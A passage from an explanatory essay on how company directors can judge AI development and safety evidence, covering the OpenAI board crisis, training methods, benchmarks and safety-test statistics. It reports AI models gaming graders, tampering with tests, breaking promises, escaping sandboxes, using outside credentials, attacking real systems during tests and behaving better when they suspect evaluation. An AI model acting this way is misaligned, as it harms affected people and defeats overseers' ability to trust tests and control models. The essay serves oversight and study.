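Toner and McCauley give the third explanation, that the directors could not do their job because Altman kept things from them. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to the trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and a close associate of Musk, testified that the entire board had complained about the launch.

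Taylor and Summers have answered that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their answer is fair but limited. Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to matter much, and a company does not normally tell its board about every experiment.

A more serious charge concerns safety. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, which made it basically impossible to know how well they were working. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports similar testimony from McCauley, who told the court that the nonprofit's directors had a mandate to oversee the business beneath them, and that their main way of doing so "was being called into question". She also said that Altman had lied to another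 director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

This account is compatible with the findings of WilmerHale, which found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" and blamed a breakdown in trust instead. The directors may not have thought any particular model was dangerous, and still have concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them about safety or anything else. A loss of trust is also a safety problem when directors depend on management's reports.

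OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so it is hard to say how far the firm looked into safety processes. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the same deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Toner and McCauley did not accept that the matter was closed. In a joint statement carried by Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), they repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

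The evidence that the board lacked information is good, because several witnesses described the problem under oath. But this lack of information does not entirely excuse the directors. By Zilis's account they were complaining about being left out in late 2022, and a year later they still had no dependable way to check what Altman said. They could have required written reports on the safety reviews, or met the people who ran them, without Altman in the room. OpenAI did not announce an anonymous whistleblower hotline until March 2024, when D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

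The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But they could not make hundreds of employees stay, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The directors' authority was useful only if enough of the staff accepted it, and the directors did little to find out beforehand whether they would.

### The first replacement board

The people who chose the new directors evidently thought the old ones lacked experience. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes text messages from November 21 in which Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible members. They suggested mostly business leaders, such as former heads of Xerox, LinkedIn and the Gates Foundation. Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to Google and Amazon. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety. Nadella said he did not think safety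 was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity".

Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board while Musk was buying it, so he had seen a corporate crisis from the inside. Fortune (2025) called Summers a "marquee appointment", though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought he was smart but "so mercurial" and too risky.

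Others wanted a different kind of board. In an opinion piece for The Information, the entrepreneur Tom Chavez suggested a political strategist, a neuroscientist, a computer scientist who also knew other disciplines, and specialists in data ethics and the philosophy of mind. Chavez also concluded that a board not aligned with management and investors leads to chaos. That conclusion is awkward for OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to oppose investors when the mission required it.

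In March 2024 OpenAI put Altman back on the board and added three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI stressed their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. The new board therefore knew much more than the old one about governing large organisations, but less about machine learning, because Sutskever had left. None of its outside directors was a machine-learning researcher until Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined in August 2024.

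The new board was calmer. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" over six months of almost daily contact. Murati, who worked for him until late that year, testified that the problems with his management had continued after his return. Both accounts could be true if Altman treated directors he had helped to choose differently from his own executives, but it's also possible that the experienced directors saw less conflict because they didn't look as hard for it.

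### The missing competence

The old board most lacked skill in using its powers. The directors needed to check their evidence, win over the person they had chosen to take charge and give employees a reason to accept the decision. None of this required knowing how a neural network works. More board experience might also have led them to insist on better information a year earlier, when a dispute over reporting would have been far less dangerous than firing the chief executive.

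A better process might still not have been enough. Altman was popular, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for employees to leave. The best reason to think a better process could have changed the result is that Murati had her own complaints about Altman, and her choice of side carried weight with the staff. Toner said in a deposition that Murati was watching to see which side would win without realising that she was the one deciding it.

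The crisis is much weaker evidence that a board can do without technical knowledge, because the directors did not have to decide that November whether a model was too dangerous to release. If they had, an experienced chairman could have organised the inquiry properly, but someone on the board would still have had to understand its findings.

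## How much machine learning must a director understand?

A director needs to understand enough machine learning to follow two researchers who disagree about whether a training choice created a danger, but does not need to be able to train a model. A fair test is whether the director, after hearing both researchers, could name the evidence that would settle the disagreement. A director who can name that evidence will notice when management has not produced it.

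Developers usually train a model in three stages, pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and each brings its own risks.

### Pretraining

Pretraining turns a huge collection of text into a model. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model guess each token from the ones before it. After each guess, software adjusts the model's weights to make the right token slightly more likely. After trillions of guesses, the model has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it guess. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this process produces.

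Nobody picks a model's abilities one by one, so the developer has to find out after training what it can do. Text that teaches a model biology also teaches it some of what a weapon-maker would want to know. Pachocki expects further progress to bring more transformative abilities and admits that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). A director should ask what the company left out of the training text and which dangerous abilities its tests would miss.

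### Fine-tuning

A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen text, such as questions with good answers.

Training a model on a fairly small amount of text can change it a lot. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models false claims about who preferred which style of computer code. Each set of claims took about 4,600 invented documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals for a European law that does not exist, and this training changed the code the models wrote. Careless or malicious text could presumably have a similar effect.

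Directors should know who wrote or chose the training examples. They should also ask whether the company repeated its safety tests after the last round of training, because any earlier results came from a different model.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader, such as a set of automatic checks on code or another model, scores each attempt. Software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to teach a model to solve science problems and write code, and to be honest and harmless, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

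A grader can reward only what it detects. If it checks whether a program passes tests, a model can score well by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests. Tampering is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developer intended. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify bad behaviour even if only one of them is flawed.

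Reinforcement learning can also fail because the model hardly ever tries the behaviour the developer wants. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments with small games in which a familiar action usually worked but another was sometimes better. When 1 of every 23 decisions in the models' earlier training text showed a switch to the other action, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with one version of reinforcement learning. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the old habit and left the models performing worse than before. Similarly, if a model almost never stops to ask permission, safety training could fail because it has few chances to reward asking.

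A director has good reason to ask what exactly the grader checks and how often staff caught the model cheating. They could also ask to read a few of the highest-scoring attempts.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability it gave to the right word. Perplexity is one divided by that figure, so here it is 4, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each right word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have 1.

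Researchers often quote the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69, so lower is better on both measures. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic and OpenAI cut text into tokens differently, which could easily mislead a director into concluding that Anthropic was far ahead. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 and the word is a single token, the perplexity is 4. If another developer cuts the word into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of 1/2, the word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity per token is 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI also measured its models on its own code, which Anthropic presumably does not have.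 Loss is therefore much better for comparing one company's models with each other than for comparing companies.

### Benchmark scores and real ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets developers compare models. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't been trained on the answers can't score much above 93%. A director who saw only MMLU scores would have wrongly thought progress had nearly stopped, because the scores were already close to that limit.

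Scores can also overstate a model's ability. The questions may have leaked into the training text, or the developer may have trained the model on very similar ones. A subtler cause is the limit testers usually set on how many tokens a model may use on a question. A model that hits the limit before finishing gets no credit. If training teaches it to finish sooner, its score rises even though it could already have solved the same questions with a higher limit.

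*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines twenty published pairs of models and splits the improvement from reinforcement learning into finishing within the limit, answering more reliably, and solving problems that were previously out of reach. It finds that the last is rare. The models were much smaller than those at the frontier, and the main test was competition mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for the newest systems.

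Reliability still matters for safety. A model that breaks into a practice network nine times out of ten is more dangerous than one that succeeds once in ten, even if both can use the same techniques. When management reports a higher score, a director should ask whether the old model could have matched it with more attempts or more time. If so, the old model may already have posed the same danger, and the company may be selling it.

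### Learning to please the grader

During training, a model that does what its developers want is hard to distinguish from one that does whatever the grader rewards, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, call a model's behaviour reward-seeking when it depends on what the model has learned about its grader. To detect it, they create conflicts between what the grader would reward and what someone else wants.

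They took saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from early and late in one run of reinforcement learning, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Then they gave both copies a coding task that forced them to choose between finishing it and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copies broke the promise this often:

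| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 9% is the more revealing of its figures because it had already broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents. It became honest when it read that honesty scored well, even though in the same documents OpenAI's leaders preferred that it finish the task. Its honesty seems to have depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward.

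The researchers also ran a more neutral test about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its preferences changed comparatively little.

These were versions of o3 from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the model customers used. The researchers also limit their conclusions to the kind of coding task they tested. Even so, the result should worry a director, because the late version had received more of the training that makes models useful.

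*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework which predicts that training on a wider variety of tasks would encourage reward-seeking rather than reduce it, if the total amount of computing stays the same. The model would get less practice at tricks that work in only one environment, whereas working out what the grader wants would help in all of them. This is still a prediction, and a director who hears that broader training has fixed the problem should ask whether anyone has tested that.

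### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A director might wonder which company to believe.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* aims to show how much of the work AI does. The company distinguishes AI that collaborates from AI that leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and they might rate Claude too high or too low. Nobody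 can tell unless people check a sample.

DeepMind, too, assessed its own work, and it looked at results. Its findings come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

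Both reports could be accurate. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude led took half as long as before and everything else took the same time. Total working time would fall to 87% of its previous level, and the company would move about 1.15 times as fast. Even if Claude's share took no time, the company would move only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or lower, if researchers mostly wait for computing power. A gain of 15% could be hard to spot in an index that also moves for other reasons.

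AI progress can speed up for many reasons besides AI helping to build its successors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, which roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Nearly two years later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research. DeepMind's report attributed Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in late November that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Either something had changed within weeks, or the interview and the report used different definitions, and a director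 at Google should find out which.

METR, an outside evaluation group, examined Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. That is no reason to withhold it from Anthropic's own directors, who should ask to read it.

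Directors could learn more by asking each company to make the other's measurement over the same months. Anthropic would show whether its results had accelerated, and DeepMind would estimate how much of its research AI led. Outsiders could re-rate a sample of the work, and similar teams could attempt similar projects with and without AI. None of this will get easier with time, as suggested by the title of METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

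### Should perplexity set the limits?

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" to what they build, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as MMLU did, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 puts an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra. Another drop of that size would bring OpenAI to 0.703, just above Pachocki's range.

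Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and three objections. The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of four older OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
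| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a decisive argument against using loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which also included unspecified "other measurements".

Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make its figure look worse without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how the final part of pretraining runs. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy, but thinks most of the alternatives are even easier to manipulate.

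Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which risks reward hacking. The evidence for this is weaker. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better in an automated audit for bad behaviour, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its score, and Kaplan calls the results preliminary. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

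Directors at both companies should consider how their company's interests may influence its arguments. Anthropic's tokens are smaller, so it would look closer to any limit that ignored the difference. Its directors might ask whether the company would have raised the same objections to a measure that favoured it. OpenAI's staff were quick to say that adjusting for token size was not hard. Its directors might ask what the company would do if it reached a limit. If it would carry on with reinforcement learning, the limit would not restrain it much.

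The two companies disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add an index score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Both companies have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. A board could reasonably support all of these measures without deciding who is right about perplexity.

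### What only a specialist can supply

With some vocabulary and a willingness to look foolish, any director can learn to ask what a grader checks, or to notice that Anthropic and DeepMind measured different things. Judging whether management's answer is right often takes a specialist. Kaplan's claim that a developer could spoil its loss figure without damaging the model is easy to follow, but only someone who has trained large models can say how hard that would be in practice, or how an auditor would catch it.

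Specialists also spot problems in evidence that looks convincing. Højmark and colleagues first tried a simpler experiment, in which each model's documents described the wishes of only one authority. The experiment failed on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular authority. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed about as much whichever authority the documents described. A sensible generalist would probably have accepted the simpler experiment and drawn the wrong conclusion.

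A specialist on the board can also be wrong, or too attached to a favourite theory, so the other directors need to know enough to notice when the specialist's answer does not address their question.

### How long it takes to learn, and how long it lasts

In a 2024 forum discussion of OpenAI's board, one commenter guessed that a director who studied for 15 hours a week, reading papers and perhaps learning to train models, could gain most of the expertise the commenter thought necessary within a year. That is 780 hours of study, and it aims at more expertise than most directors need. Another commenter replied that OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 listed some outside directors at 3 hours a week for all their board work. At that rate, 780 hours of study would take five years, even if the directors did no other board work.

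Following a dispute like the one between Pachocki and Kaplan takes much less, probably tens of hours with a good teacher and real documents from the company. But directors have to keep their knowledge up to date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* said that the industry had made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4 and had turned to reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI's loss figures fit that account up to GPT-5.2. But Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may partly explain the shape of the loss curve. If the curve is right, a director who had mastered the subject in 2025 would have been wrong about an important part of it in 2026.

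Some of this outdated knowledge is in the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models partly by whether their training used more than 10^26 computing operations. 机器之心 reports that in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A director who still judged a model's power by the size of its training run would have underestimated several of the world's most capable models.

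## How can a director tell what a safety test or interpretability result proves?

Much of the safety evidence that reaches a board takes the form "we tested for this and found nothing". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. A director voting on a release needs to know whether the model sandbags, and has to make several assumptions to infer that from a search that found nothing.

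A director who takes a test with no recorded failures as evidence that a model is safe is making several assumptions. One is that staff ran enough trials to catch a rare failure and brought out the model's full ability in settings close to real use. Another is that the model behaved as it would have if it had not suspected a test. The director is also assuming that nobody picked the test because the model was likely to pass it. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a dangerous model can pass without a recorded failure.

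### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers give a model 300 chances to do something harmful and it never does. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99 to the power of 300). Statisticians would therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

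Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limit, so a director can work it out during a meeting.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But the limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials were 30 situations each worded ten ways, and the wording made little difference, the testers effectively ran about 30 trials and the limit is nearly 10%. Testers also learn little from 300 ordinary requests about how the model behaves when someone spends a week trying to trick it.

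A very small test can miss even a common failure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. If AISI had stopped after five runs, it would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such failure.

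### Failures that testers don't see

A large number of successful trials is good evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR.

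Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search, both because the search was larger and because it found the incidents Anthropic already knew about, which shows that it could detect at least some of what it was looking for. Staff can run that check on any monitor by planting known failures and counting how many it catches. If the monitor catches half of them, 300 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 2%.

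Testers may also fail at elicitation, which means bringing out the abilities a model has. A model with its safeguards on might refuse every question about weapons and score zero, but that shows only that it refuses. Someone who bypassed the safeguards could still get the answers. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

Test results also depend on who is using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight computer-based biology benchmarks. But the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities.

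Directors will find it harder to check whether a test is realistic. A simulated company may have no real customers, and its computers may return oddly tidy data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real work. Directors should expect any test of behaviour to include this measurement.

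Staff who want to release a model can get a clean result without cheating. They can choose among a dozen reasonable tests, decide after the model fails one that the test was faulty, and report only the others. Each decision might be defensible. The best protection is a list, written before testing starts, of every planned test and the result that would count as a failure.

### The sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2

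In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

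AISI tested a pre-release version of the same model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

These findings support the claim that Mythos 5.2 broke out of Anthropic's test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. They do not support the claim that it would break out in 3.1% of similar situations in real use, because it may behave better when it suspects a test. Nor do they show that it did behave better for that reason, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. The two figures also come from different tests by different organisations, so nobody can use one to correct the other.

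A director should ask how many scenarios the 3.1% failure rate is based on. One failure in 32 scenarios and 31 failures in 1,000 would both give that figure, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16% in the first case and only about 4% in the second.

Directors also need to know whether a model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic's system card hardly addresses this. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, 36% of Opus 5.5's and 32% of Opus 5's. But cheema found almost nothing on whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how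 much.

An outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced this to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, chosen because it was likely to show a difference. Anthropic's directors could ask staff to repeat the experiment on many tasks.

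Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, despite showing somewhat less evaluation awareness. If suspicion were the main cause of the improvement, Opus 5.5 should probably have done worse.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. When Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's hacking test, it had often reasoned that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model that mistakes real work for a test could therefore do harm that it would otherwise avoid. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to have thought that nothing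 was real. Directors should be more cautious about accepting good behaviour as evidence of safety than about accepting bad behaviour as evidence of danger.

Another AISI test measured how well models could escape a sandbox when told to, while Anthropic measured how often its models strayed outside. Both figures can therefore be right, even though they seem to conflict. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the AISI work, reports that researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Mythos 5.2 seems to leave its sandbox less often than Mythos 5 did, and to be better at escaping than earlier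 models when it tries.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of dangerous knowledge usually happen on a computer, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 people had only the internet, with AI blocked.

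The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The study was more careful than most tests by AI developers, since the researchers registered this measure in advance and the people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

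Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly worse, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the other group. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A summary that reported "no significant difference" would be accurate but would omit this range.

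The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A director should ask for this figure, called statistical power, whenever management reports no effect.

Some other results suggest that AI did help a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

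The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many people had failed to assemble DNA because they used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and the models had often given bad advice. Only 29 of the 77 had started with the right pieces and method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so poor manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the original results implied. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could easily find a larger effect. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

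Two organisations that funded the trial each had a representative on its advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The funders had no authority over the design, and registering the main measure in advance limited anyone's ability to influence the result.

### How a company judges a biology threshold

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with creating new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

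The decision on Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgment goes into interpreting a safety test. Anthropic gave people 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help, on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths, and had graders assess their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5.

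Other results suggested the opposite. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it. Without such a score, each new model can do a little better than the last and still be judged to fall short, because people decide how much better is enough after seeing the results. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. The teams had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so some of the low scores may reflect a failure to draw out what the model can do.

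A company can also change a threshold's wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. There may have been good reasons for the update, but a director should still ask to see both versions and ask whether the latest model would have crossed the old threshold.

### What interpretability can show

If a model can behave differently in a test, an obvious remedy is to look inside it. Researchers have three main tools for this.

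A probe is a detector for one thing that researchers chose in advance. To build a probe for lying, they might run a model on honest and dishonest answers, record its internal activity and fit a formula that separates the two. A high reading later means that the model's activity resembles its activity on the dishonest examples. It does not prove that the model is lying, because the dishonest examples might also have been longer or more dramatic, and the probe might have learned to detect one of those differences instead.

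Software finds learned features by breaking the model's internal activity into a very large number of recurring patterns, so researchers don't have to choose a concept first. People or other models then look at the text that activates each pattern most and give the pattern a name. They might name a pattern "being tested" if it is active whenever the text mentions exams. The name is a guess, but researchers can check it by strengthening or suppressing the pattern and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

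A traced circuit links features into a sequence of steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers traced its steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". They reported getting satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced the steps in a simplified copy of the model, and the best such copy matched the original's next word only about half the time.

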